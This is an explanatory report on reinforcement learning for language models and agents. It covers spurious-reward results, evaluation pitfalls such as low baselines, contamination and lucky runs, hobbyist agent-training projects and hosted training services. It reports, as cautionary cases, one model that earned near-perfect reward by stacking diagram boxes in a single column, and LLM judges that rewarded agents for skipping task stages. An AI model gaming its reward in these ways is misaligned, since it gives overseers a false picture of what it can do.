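In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps. They tried several substitutes for the usual check of the answer and tested the model on MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems. Before this training, the model scored 49.4%.

| An attempt earned a reward of 1 if | Gain (points) |
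|---|---|
| its answer was correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matched the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| its answer matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a simulated coin came up heads | 21.4 |
| it put any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A reward decided by coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability that raised its score. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, even though it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 35% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. Forcing the model to begin with a statement that it would use Python raised its score by 15 points without any training.

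Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. An amateur who used only Qwen could have concluded that random rewards are a good way to train a model. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues still advise testing new methods on several model families. That advice matters here because all five of the stability studies discussed earlier used Qwen.

Shao and colleagues think that clipping, which limits how far one batch can move a token's probability, gives the model a direction to drift in even when rewards are random and GRPO's advantages average out to zero. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a token that starts at 85% probability and can move by 20% of that either way. Below 68%, clipping blocks further pushes downward but still allows pushes upward, so the probability recovers. The upper limit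 is 102%, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks pushes upward. The token therefore tends to rise whatever the rewards are. A token that starts at 50% can reach both of its limits, 40% and 60%, so the two effects roughly cancel.

On this account, random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same effect in a problem with two equally good choices, where GRPO increased the probability of the choice that was more likely at the start. But researchers still disagree about whether the effect is large enough to explain the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the variety of the model's output.

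### Baselines that are too low

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) compared the scores that seven widely shared papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, reported for untrained models with scores published elsewhere. Most of the papers had reported starting scores that were much too low, which exaggerated the gains from training.

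The 49.4% baseline for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is one example. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured 64.3% for the same untrained model on the same problems. With 64.3% as the baseline, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to 14.2. In quite a few of the cases Chandak and colleagues examined, the trained model scored below the corrected baseline.

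However, comparing scores from different setups is also a mismatch, because the better setup might have raised the trained model's score too. The real gains could therefore fall between the two sets of figures or even outside them, and only retesting both models in the same setup would show what they are.

A low baseline often comes from the answer format. If the scoring code looks for the answer in a box, a correct answer outside the box scores 0. The model soon learns to use the box during training, so its score rises even though it hasn't become better at mathematics. The reward in the last row of the table depended only on whether the model used the box, so that row shows how large this effect can be.

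Prompts can matter even more. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a meaningless prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, almost as much as training with random rewards did. Wu and colleagues found that the model scored much higher without its chat template. Much of its apparent gain from training only brought it up to the score it could already reach without the template. A tight limit on answer length can also mislead, because it cuts off the original model's long answers and makes a model that has only learned to be brief look more capable.

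The format of an agent's tool calls causes the same problem. Learning that format helps the shop owner, because a malformed refund request fails. But she might get the same improvement without training by putting one example in the prompt, so she should include that example when she measures the original model's baseline.

### Test questions the model has already seen

Companies train base models on huge amounts of text from the web, which can include public test questions and their solutions. To check for this, Wu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the problems without seeing them in full. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a test released after the Qwen model, Qwen's rate of exact completions fell to zero.

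They then generated arithmetic problems from random numbers, which the model could not have seen, and trained it on 700 of them. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model, rewarding answers at random made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers ruined the model's performance. The team concluded that random rewards had helped Qwen recall memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this view and identifies layers through which such training switches a model from reasoning to recall.

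Newer experiments suggest that memorization isn't the whole explanation. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also generated new arithmetic problems, yet some runs with random rewards produced large gains. They used OLMo 2, whose developers publish copies saved at different points in its original training. Early copies hardly improved even with correct rewards. Later copies improved with correct rewards, and copies from the final stage sometimes improved greatly with random ones.

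In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised the score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run ever scored above 23%. They conclude that random rewards can bring out an ability that the model has but rarely uses, if the prompt calls for it. They report the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

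*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, lists clipping, memorised questions and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations and leaves the question open. Memorisation may also affect newer models, since Wu and colleagues found similar signs of it in Qwen3. The implications for agents are less clear, because all the random-reward experiments described here used questions that a model answers in one response, without tools.

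The shop owner's past requests are private, so her base model has probably never seen them. But she can still leak test examples into her own training data. If a customer sent almost the same complaint twice, one copy may end up in the training set and the other in the test set. She can avoid most of this leakage by removing near-duplicates, then training on older requests and testing on newer ones.

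### Small tests and lucky runs

Even a clean test gives a score that depends partly on chance. Suppose a model can solve half of all questions of a certain kind, and the test contains 30 of them. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091, or about 9 points.

On a 30-question test, a model that averages 50% will score between 32% and 68% about 95% of the time. The standard error of its score is about 9 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such models is about 13 points if their errors are independent. A gain of 10 points, or three questions, could therefore easily be luck. For a gain of 5 points to be twice its standard error, each model needs to answer about 800 questions.

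The comparison is more precise if both models attempt the same tasks and the tester counts the tasks on which their results differ. Suppose the shop owner's trained model solves 26 requests that the original failed and fails 6 that the original solved. If training had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tests. Her 100 requests are enough to confirm a 20-point gain like this one, but not a 5-point gain.

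Hochlehnert and colleagues measured this kind of luck by testing nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, one model's scores could vary by as much as 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, also moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same test on different computing clusters moved them by up to 8. The researchers then retested published models under standard conditions, with ten seeds for the small tests. The table gives some of the average scores in percent:

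| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B, the starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1, trained from it | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| DeepScaleR, trained from it | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the starting model | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| LIMR, trained from it | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero, trained from it | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement from Open-RS, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests. DeepScaleR improved on all three tests in the table. LIMR and Oat-Zero gained 12 to 15 points on MATH-500 and improved on AIME 2024, but gained nothing on the newer AIME 2025. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, in which a model improves on familiar questions without getting better at new ones. Some of the published gains therefore held up, but testing on a single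 old benchmark could not have shown which ones.

Repeating a test with more seeds reduces the luck in a model's answers, but not the luck in which questions were chosen. A model that always solves the same 15 of 30 questions scores 50% with every seed, but it might score 40% or 60% on another 30 questions. Only testing on more questions reduces that uncertainty.

Luck in the training run can have an even larger effect. In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments, 16 runs with random rewards raised the score by 4.5 points on average. The best run went from 13.5% to 80%, while the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. Someone who published only the best run would report a gain of 66 points, even though the rewards were random.

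Choosing the best saved version by its test score causes the same bias. If ten versions are equally good and their errors on a 30-question test are independent, the highest score will be about 14 points too high on average. In practice the bias is smaller, because versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions. A held-out test, such as SWE-bench Pro in the Arctic-SWE experiments, avoids this bias.

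### New ability or greater reliability

A gain that passes all these checks may mean that the model has learned to solve tasks it could never solve before, or that it more reliably solves tasks it already solved occasionally.

Researchers separate the two by giving the model several tries. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. To estimate pass@k for a task, they run n attempts, count the c successes and calculate

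pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 8 of 64 attempts succeed, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is 68%. With a large k, pass@k approaches the share of tasks that the model can solve at all.

Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning on mathematics mostly adds reliability, because the original model catches up with the trained one when both get many tries. DeepScaleR's results on AIME 2024 fit that pattern. Hochlehnert and colleagues reported that it led its starting model by 9 points with one try and by 0.2 points with ten. On AIME 2025, though, it still led by 2.2 points with ten tries. Wu and colleagues found stronger evidence of new ability in their arithmetic experiment, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model.

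Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this on an agent with a search tool. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, then gave the original and trained models 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required two searches, the second depending on the results of the first. The original model solved 77 of the questions at least once. The trained model solved 81, including five that the original never solved, but it failed one that the original had solved.

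Zhai and colleagues conclude that training gave the agent new ability, but results changed on only six questions, which is weak evidence. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. On mathematics problems without search, which the training didn't cover, the trained model gained three and lost three. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a task is impossible, since a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 53% chance of failing all 64. The researchers' own analysis suggests that training mainly shifted the agent towards strategies it already had.

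On a single try, the trained agent scored 33.5%, slightly below the original's 36.3%. An agent gets only one attempt at a customer's refund request, so for the shop owner this would have been a failed training run, even if the agent had gained some new ability.

Training can be worthwhile even if it only makes a model more reliable. Suppose the original model has a 30% chance of success on every request, while the trained model always succeeds on 80% of requests and always fails on the rest. With eight tries per request, the original succeeds on 94% of requests and the trained model on 80%. But an owner whose agent issues refunds can't issue eight and keep the right one. With one try per request, training raises the success rate from 30% to 80%.

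Tasks that the original model never solves still require a stronger base model or good examples to imitate, and imitation doesn't always help. In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning scored 13.5 points higher than its starting model on AIME 2024 with ten tries. But in Zhai and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on 200 constructed examples reduced the number of two-search questions the agent could solve from 77 to 73.

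### What a hobbyist's claim needs

An outsider has good reason to believe a claim of improvement if the hobbyist does the following:

1. **Match the baseline.** Test the original and trained models with the same tasks, harness, length limit and scoring code. Give the original a good prompt with an example of the required format, and spend as much effort on its sampling settings as on the trained model's.
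2. **Hold out a test.** Use at least 100 tasks for a large gain and several hundred for a small one. The tasks should be private or newer than the base model. Choose settings and the saved version on other tasks, then run the test once.
3. **Repeat the training.** Train with at least three seeds and report every run, including those that collapsed. If the test is small, also repeat it with about ten seeds for each model.
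4. **Try a second model family.** This matters most to someone who claims to have found a better method. The shop owner can skip it if she claims only that her own model has improved.
5. **Run a random-reward control.** Repeat the training with coin tosses in place of the verifier, using as many seeds. Only the gain beyond the control's is evidence that the verifier taught the model something. Another control, which rewards any well-formed tool call, shows how much of the gain comes from format.

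Chandak and colleagues also ask researchers to publish the trained weights and the model's individual answers, so that others can check the scoring.

Testing every combination of three seeds, two model families and two kinds of reward takes 12 training runs. That is about half a day of computing for a task as short as Prime Intellect's name-sorting example, but five weeks if each run takes as long as the 70-hour one on the Arctic-SWE server, which few amateurs could afford. The matched baseline needs no training, so there is little reason to leave it out.

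## What hobbyists and lone developers have achieved since 2025

Most public results from small projects come from people with some experience. The earliest projects were attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's work on its R1 model.

### Reproductions of DeepSeek-R1

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, led the best-known attempt to repeat its training cheaply. In *TinyZero*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on multiplication and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model with three billion weights, trained on two GPUs, learned to search through combinations and check its own answers. A model with half a billion weights was trained on one GPU but never learned to reason. The team put the cost at under $30.

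The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported that Pan's team claimed to have reproduced DeepSeek's chatbot. The team reproduced only one effect of DeepSeek's training, on two narrow kinds of arithmetic and without tools. This counts as a reproduction, and the team's members were researchers.

Around the same time, Will Brown, who later wrote the verifiers library, published a short script that used GRPO to train a model on school math problems, and Hugging Face started Open-R1, an open project to reconstruct DeepSeek's training. Only Brown's script is a fair example of what one person can do, because Hugging Face employs people who work on training full time.

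Students and hobbyists have since run similar experiments. In the bachelor's thesis *No Supervision, No Problem*, Steringa used GRPO to train four small Qwen models on problems from GSM8K. The two models specialised in mathematics improved significantly, and the two general ones modestly. But random rewards also raised the score of a larger mathematics model from the same company, so gains with such models are weak evidence that the models learned anything from the verifier.

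*GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B*, a personal project, examines why a model's score rose after training. On some questions, the untrained model knew the answer but didn't put it in the required tag. On others, it made a real mistake, such as calculating 40 hours at $10 an hour as $40, and the trained model got the sum right. The score rose by 16.7 points under lenient marking, and the project attributes most of that gain to clearer working.

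### OpenPipe's email agent

In spring 2025, OpenPipe announced ART-E, an early example of an agent with a practical task. It searches an inbox for emails using keywords it chooses. kcorbitt, one of its developers, wrote on the forum Hacker News that reinforcement learning suits tasks whose answers are easier to check than to produce. He hadn't known which search strategy would work best, and the model found one through training.

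He called the results "surprisingly good" but gave no figures in that discussion. The project is an attempt to train an agent for the builder's own task, but it used a training library that OpenPipe wrote. Its success would therefore show what the toolmakers can do, and their customers may be able to do much less.

### Dan Austin's projects

Dan Austin, who publishes as Danau5tin, has left the most detailed record of one person's work. According to *AI Trains AI*, an outside review of his latest project, he describes himself as a principal software engineer at Microsoft. He is not a novice, but he counts as an amateur here because he builds these projects without a training team.

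*Calculator Agent Training with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* describes how one developer trained two Qwen2.5 models to send a calculator nested requests, with one operation inside another. A language model wrote the practice questions, and a short Python script computed the answers so that they didn't depend on a model's arithmetic. The reward combined a check of the final answer with a score from Claude 3.5 Haiku for how well the model had used the calculator.

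| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Hardware | Time | GPU cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.6% | 34% | 8 RTX 6000 Ada | 2 h 56 min | $18 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 27% | 89% | 4 A100 | 3 h 7 min | $24 |

These costs cover only the successful runs, not the judge's fees or the earlier work on the reward. The smaller model was probably able to start learning because the judge gave credit for partly correct tool use. Its average reward began at about 0.2, even though its success rate was only 0.6%. At that rate, only about one in twenty groups of eight attempts would contain a correct answer, so correct answers alone would have given the model little to learn from.

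Austin convincingly trained an agent for his own task, though the task was easy. He tested the models on separate questions, but designed them to cover the same situations as the training data. It is less clear whether the training was worthwhile. After a reader suggested the newer Qwen3 models, Austin found that the version with four billion weights scored 82% without further training. Qwen had released it seven months after Qwen2.5, so someone willing to wait and use a slightly larger model could have had most of the improvement without training anything.

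In July 2025 Austin released his next, much larger project, *Terminal-Bench-RL*, which trains agents to work on a command line. It included 331 tasks and gave every rollout its own isolated container. He ran it on as many as 32 H100 GPUs to check that it worked, but estimated that a full training run would cost £30,000 to £50,000, which he couldn't afford. His longest run, with a smaller model on two A100s, lasted just over 60 steps, and he didn't expect that model to learn the tasks.

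The agent nevertheless reached 19th place on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, with a score of 13.75%. It did so using a good prompt and well-designed tools around Qwen3-32B, with no further training of the model. Austin said so plainly, but some readers of his *Show HN* post (2025) missed it. One took the result as evidence that little protects the large laboratories from competition, and another had to point out that the post contained no training result. Building the system was a considerable feat of engineering, but the project achieved none of the three levels used here.

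Austin's project also shows how much a lone developer has to check. He found critical bugs in the other frameworks he tried before settling on rLLM. He wanted a language model to supply 35% of the reward by judging how the agent worked, so he tested candidate judges on example rollouts. Several gave high scores to agents that had skipped whole stages of the task. Claude Sonnet 4 was the strictest, but it passed only 47% of his tests and cost too much for a long run.

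### Training a model to train models

After another project, Orca-Agent-RL, Austin released ai-trains-ai in July 2026. Its agent learns to write training jobs for smaller models, so one training loop runs inside another:

1. The outer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, receives a description of a skill that a small model should learn. It writes the tasks, tools, scoring code and settings for a training run.
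2. A validation program rejects jobs that would not run.
3. Prime-rl uses an accepted job to train a Qwen3 model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights. The outer model chooses the size, but it cannot see the result and try again.
4. A hidden test measures the small model's score and its improvement over the better of the two untrained models.
5. The result becomes part of the outer model's reward, and GRPO updates the outer model's adapter.

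Each rollout of the outer model can therefore contain an entire training run. Austin ran the outer training through Tinker, a hosted service, and rented GPUs for the inner runs. Over 54 outer updates, the system completed about 1,750 training jobs, or about 32 per update.

The reward rose from around zero to a peak of 0.63 and ended at 0.55. But 35% of the reward depended on submitting valid jobs efficiently, and *AI Trains AI* concludes that the early gains came mainly from writing jobs that ran at all. The small models improved noticeably only in the second half. By then the outer model had also learned to pick the larger of the two small models, whose share of jobs rose from 42% to 95%, a sensible choice that doesn't take much insight into training.

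To see whether the skill carried over, Austin tested the agent on a kind of task that he had kept out of training, sorting incident reports. In *ai-trains-ai trainer agent (LoRA adapter, step 34)*, he reports an average reward of 0.399 before training, 0.545 after 34 updates and 0.49 after 54, with ten trials each. He warns that these averages are noisy. If single trials typically fall about 0.2 from their average, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

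0.2 × √(2/10) = 0.09

The gain would then be about 1.6 standard errors at update 34 and only about one at the end. Austin also released the version from update 34 because it scored highest on this task, which makes its score look better than it would on a fresh test. The project produced an agent for the developer's own task, but its improvement still needs confirmation.

In an earlier version, a score for using tools was supposed to contribute 0.4 of the reward, but the code looked for the tool's name in the wrong field. Austin's tests all passed because they used a different data format from the real system. In early trials, the score never registered a tool call, yet the total reward kept rising because the model was improving on the other parts of the reward.

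This fault closely resembles the AWS engineers' code test that never ran, and charting each part of the reward separately would have exposed it too. After finding it, Austin threw away the trained weights, redesigned the tasks and started again. The 54 updates described above come from the new run. He was an experienced engineer on at least his third such project and had written tests for his scoring code, so a novice could easily have made the same mistake and never found it.

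### A debugging agent with a proper test

The clearest success by a lone developer is *Multi-Turn RL for Code Debugging* (2026), published under the name AndrewLngdn. The developer invented a small language for querying tables and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to repair programs written in it. The model has eight turns to run code, inspect tables, read documentation and submit a repair. A submission earns a reward of 1 if it returns the right rows and 0 otherwise.

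The table gives the share of held-out problems each version solved:

| Method | One simple error (481 problems) | Error earlier in the program (200) | Several errors and unclear intent (177) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five prompts | 50.5% | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.3% | 40.0% | 7.9% |
| GRPO | 78.8% | 54.0% | 14.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 86.1% | 70.5% | 28.2% |

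GRPO alone beat fine-tuning alone in every column, and the combination beat both. The fine-tuning used 1,593 successful attempts by GPT-5-mini, a commercial model. The developer acknowledges that fine-tuning might have done better with more examples.

The developer tested the model unusually carefully for a personal project. The training and test problems used databases with different structures, and the developer ran the final test only once, after choosing the weights. A gain of 36 points on 481 problems is far too large to come from a lucky selection of questions. But the write-up gives only one result for each method, so it doesn't show how much the outcome would vary if someone trained the model again.

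The two stages took roughly 13.5 hours on two rented A100s, which together cost about $2.50 an hour, for a total of $34. The successful run took considerable preparation. The developer changed verl's code to skip groups in which all the rewards were equal, about half of the total. A bonus for varied output, set at 0.01, then raised the model's entropy from 0.21 to 4.0 within a few steps, equivalent to picking each token at random from about 55 equally likely options. Cutting the bonus to 0.001 solved the problem.

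Even in the good run, the training reward chart was misleading. It showed no upward trend because the software excluded from the average any task that the model had learned to solve every time. Only the scores on separate validation problems showed the progress, so a beginner who watched the reward alone might have stopped the run.

But GPT-5-mini solved 95.5% of the problems the developer gave it to generate examples. These weren't the test problems, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but someone who only wanted the programs repaired would probably have been better off paying for that model.

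### When training gets stuck or learns the wrong thing

Two independent researchers, Naihin and Fallah (2026), had more trouble in *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops*. They trained Qwen3-14B to edit a program that trains a small language model for five minutes. The edits were meant to lower the small model's error, which was 1.056 with the original program.

The model learned nothing in their first GRPO runs. They cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value, penalised drift from the original model and increased the number of rollouts to 128 per update. Training then became stable, but after 38 updates the model's best edit had lowered the error by only 1.8%. Sampling the untrained model 50 times and keeping its best edit lowered the error by 2.3%. The write-up also gives two values for the drift penalty, 0.001 and 0.00001, which makes the run harder to repeat.

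Another method, SDPO, worked better. It compares the model's predictions with those of a copy that has seen feedback on the attempt, so the model can learn even when every rollout fails. The best edit from 7,920 training rollouts lowered the error by 3.1%. But when the trained and untrained models each had 50 separate tries, the trained model's best edit lowered it by 2.6% and the untrained model's by 2.3%.

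The averages are a better guide to what an owner would get from a single attempt. The error averaged 1.122 after the untrained model's edits and 1.060 after the trained model's. Training improved the results, but the unedited program's error was 1.056, so on average the trained agent still made the program slightly worse. Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model without this training, averaged 1.036.

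In *My first Vibe RL experience*, Raja, a newcomer to reinforcement learning, describes training a model to draw neat diagrams from text characters, a task it does in one response without tools. A coding assistant wrote most of the reward code, and Prime Intellect's hosted service ran the training. After 82 steps the reward was almost perfect, but the diagrams were useless.

Raja then had the assistant write test cases for the reward and corrected some of them himself. After several more days, the reward was nearly perfect again. The assistant reported no faults, but Raja looked at the diagrams and found that the model had stacked every box in a single column. Boxes in a column are easy to align, and nothing in the reward required a useful diagram. He added a third part to the reward for spreading the boxes out, and after several more attempts the results looked right to him.

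He reports that the finished model scored about twice as high as GPT-4.1 mini, but that comparison appears to rest on his own scoring code, which had been wrong twice before. Several other runs had learned too slowly or collapsed, and he got stable training only by doubling the learning rate, the opposite of what many guides would suggest. His project produced no agent, so it doesn't reach any of the three levels, but it shows that a beginner with good tools still has to notice scoring errors and failing runs himself.

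### Two research groups that published everything

In June 2026, two academic teams released complete recipes for training agents. Both teams have more people and better equipment than a hobbyist, but anyone can download their tasks, code and models.

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models using only reinforcement learning. They had a language model generate command-line tasks, repaired many of them and kept 13,565. The model with nine billion weights improved from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a gain of about 3.7 times the standard error of the difference. It also rose from 46% to 55% on SWE-bench Verified and improved with three harnesses not used in its training, so it counts as a general agent by the standard used here.

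The same recipe barely improved a stronger model with 27 billion weights, which went from 43.6% to 43.9%. Ivison and colleagues think this newer model was already too good to improve easily.

Some of their findings should encourage amateurs. They also trained the nine-billion-weight model on 12 other public collections of tasks, and several brought gains within three points of those from their own collection. Training on their unrepaired tasks still raised the Terminal-Bench score to 27.3%, even though a judging model had rated the verifiers too weak in 76% of those tasks. Tasks that the nine-billion-weight model wrote and repaired itself worked equally well.

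Each run took the team one to two days on eight servers with H100 GPUs, or about 1,500 to 3,100 GPU-hours assuming the usual eight GPUs per server. Renting the sandboxes would add about $3,150 to the cost of a run. Training often collapsed after 300 steps, but more reliable sandboxes could let it run smoothly for 1,000.

The other project, *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), mainly provides evidence for supervised fine-tuning. Its fifty authors fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 recorded attempts by other models, which raised its average score across seven benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%. They also tested two models that other groups had trained from the same base with reinforcement learning, which averaged about 27%. The comparison is uneven because those groups used only about 4,500 tasks each and concentrated on software repair.

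Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model and then trained it with reinforcement learning, and the result beat their best single-stage model of that size. Their headline score, however, is not a success for reinforcement learning.

Whether fine-tuning or reinforcement learning helps more seems to depend on the starting model. Ivison and colleagues found that training Qwen3.5 on existing fine-tuning data lowered its scores by up to 10 points, probably because the model was already strong. With the older Qwen3 8B, fine-tuning raised the Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 1.1% to 5.3%, and reinforcement learning added only about one more point. On an easier version of the benchmark, reinforcement learning added more than fine-tuning did.

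### The record and the missing failures

| Project | Builder | Training | Main result | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Six researchers | Reinforcement learning | Small model learned a number puzzle | Reproduction |
| ART-E | OpenPipe | Reinforcement learning | "Surprisingly good", by its maker's account | Own-task agent, by specialists |
| Calculator agent | Austin | Reinforcement learning | 27% to 89% | Own-task agent |
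| Terminal-Bench-RL | Austin | Short trial runs only | 13.75% without training | None |
| ai-trains-ai | Austin | Reinforcement learning | 0.399 to 0.545, then 0.49 | Own-task agent, unconfirmed |
| Debugging agent | AndrewLngdn | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 50.5% to 86.1% on simple errors | Own-task agent |
| Program-editing agent | Naihin and Fallah | Reinforcement learning | Better average edits, little gain in the best | Own-task agent, unconfirmed |
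| Text diagrams | Raja | Reinforcement learning | High reward for bad diagrams, twice | None |
| TMax, nine billion weights | Ivison and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 20.5% to 29.6% | General agent |
| OpenThoughts-Agent, 32 billion weights | Raoof and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | 22.8% to 44.8% | General agent, without reinforcement learning |

All these figures come from the people who did the training. Outsiders have at least found some of the work usable. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) credits the TMax release as "instrumental" to its research, though using someone's tasks doesn't verify their scores.

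The table can't show how often amateurs succeed, because people publish successes more readily than failures. Nobody has published the real figures, but as an invented example, suppose 100 people try to train an agent and 10 succeed. If all 10 write about it but only 5 of the other 90 do, two thirds of the published accounts will describe successes, even though only 10% of the attempts succeeded.

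Someone who reports one good training run has probably made many others that went unreported. Prime Intellect's *Releasing Lab* counts more than 10,000 training jobs by "hundreds" of users of the company's hosted platform, an average of somewhere between 10 and 50 each. Many of these were probably deliberate comparisons of settings rather than failures.

Austin's published run came from his seventh pilot, and he also describes the pilots that failed. AndrewLngdn, Naihin and Fallah, and Raja all mention runs that went wrong before one succeeded. All of them persisted until they had results to show, and most could read the code well enough to find what had gone wrong. A novice who spends $200 on runs whose reward never rises and then gives up has little reason to write about it, though such an account would be the most useful evidence of how much expertise beginners need.

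## Do hosted training services remove the need for infrastructure skill?

A hosted service runs the GPUs and lets customers train models on them over the internet. Adapters keep this affordable because many customers can share one copy of the base model. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), training a released model before the company launched its Tinker service in October 2025 meant hiring an infrastructure team, finding GPUs and debugging failed runs. The company sells the service, and its account omits free libraries such as TRL and Unsloth, which already ran on a single GPU. The account is more accurate for the largest models on Tinker, which have a trillion weights and would not fit on any GPU an amateur owns.

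Services differ mainly in how much of the training program they leave to the customer.

### Tinker's four calls

Tinker leaves the customer most of it. The customer writes a Python program, which can run on a laptop, and the program calls four functions on the company's servers:

- `sample` generates text with the current model and returns the tokens with their probabilities;
- `forward_backward` calculates gradients from the tokens and advantages that the customer sends;
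- `optim_step` uses those gradients to update the adapter;
- `save_state` stores a copy of the run, so that the customer can resume it later.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025), customers write their training program as if it would run on one processor, and Tinker distributes the work across many GPUs. Distributing the work manually takes highly specialised skills.

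The customer still has to design the loop around the calls. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 04* does this for Llama 3.1 8B and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. One update goes like this:

1. Save the current weights and connect to a copy of the model that uses them.
2. Take 16 problems, put each into the model's chat format after a worked example, and request eight answers to each.
3. Find the number in the box in each answer, and give a reward of 1 if it matches the solution and 0 otherwise.
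4. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward to get the advantages.
5. Drop every group in which all eight rewards are equal.
6. For each remaining answer, line up the tokens, the probabilities from step 2 and the advantages, with zeros over the prompt so that the update ignores it.
7. Calculate the gradients, update the adapter, record the results and start again.

To train an agent, the customer must also add a harness in step 2 to carry out tool calls, and the zeros in step 6 must cover the tool replies too. The lists in step 6 must be offset by exactly one token, because the model predicts each token from the ones before it. A program with the wrong offset could run without an error message and train the model on misaligned data.

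Thinking Machines Lab tells readers that they will watch the model's accuracy improve, but it barely changes in the tutorial's printed results. The model gave 9 right answers out of 128 in the first update and 10 out of 128 in the tenth, and between half and three quarters of the groups gave no learning signal. Ten updates are too few to expect much improvement, but a novice who saw these numbers would not know whether to wait, raise the learning rate or suspect the scoring code. The scoring code may be part of the problem, because it compares text exactly. If the solution is 18, a boxed answer of "18.00" scores 0.

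None of these decisions requires knowledge of GPUs. Thinking Machines Lab also offers a library that runs the standard training loop, so a customer with a new task writes only four functions and a dataset, according to a later tutorial from the company.

An early outside user found that Tinker removed some engineering work but left him with other work. Zhang (2025), in *Tuning ANY AI agent with Tinker X Agent-lightning*, describes connecting it to Agent-lightning, a framework he helps develop for training existing agents. He had been patching verl to accept rollouts from outside, and new versions of verl kept breaking his patches. With Tinker, he no longer had to do that or manage GPUs. But Tinker's reinforcement learning example required an environment that exchanges tokens, whereas most developers write agents that exchange messages. Adapting a number-guessing game to this format turned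 20 lines of ordinary code into 31 more difficult ones.

Zhang instead wrote his own rollout function, a converter between messages and tokens, and code to turn recorded conversations into training data. His first test rewarded a model for claiming to be a number, such as 776. The model learned this almost perfectly, but one pass through 1,000 prompts took about three hours, even with replies capped at 32 tokens. Later users need less of this code because Thinking Machines Lab's December 2025 *Tinker* announcement introduced a standard interface for messages. Zhang is a specialist, so a beginner with an existing agent would probably have stopped much earlier.

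### Services that run the loop as well

Prime Intellect promises customers of its service, Lab, "You bring the task. Lab handles the training stack." The customer supplies an environment and a short settings file like the one described earlier, and Lab runs prime-rl on its own servers. When Lab left its test phase in May 2026, it offered 14 models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Prime Intellect's *Introducing Lab* (2026) says every AI engineer "can now be an AI researcher", which is advertising rather than a finding.

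Prime Intellect at first charged for Lab by the token, so customers didn't pay for the time GPUs sat idle waiting for a slow tool. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that by October 2026 Prime Intellect charged for on-demand training by the GPU-hour. If that is right, customers may now have to pay for that idle time.

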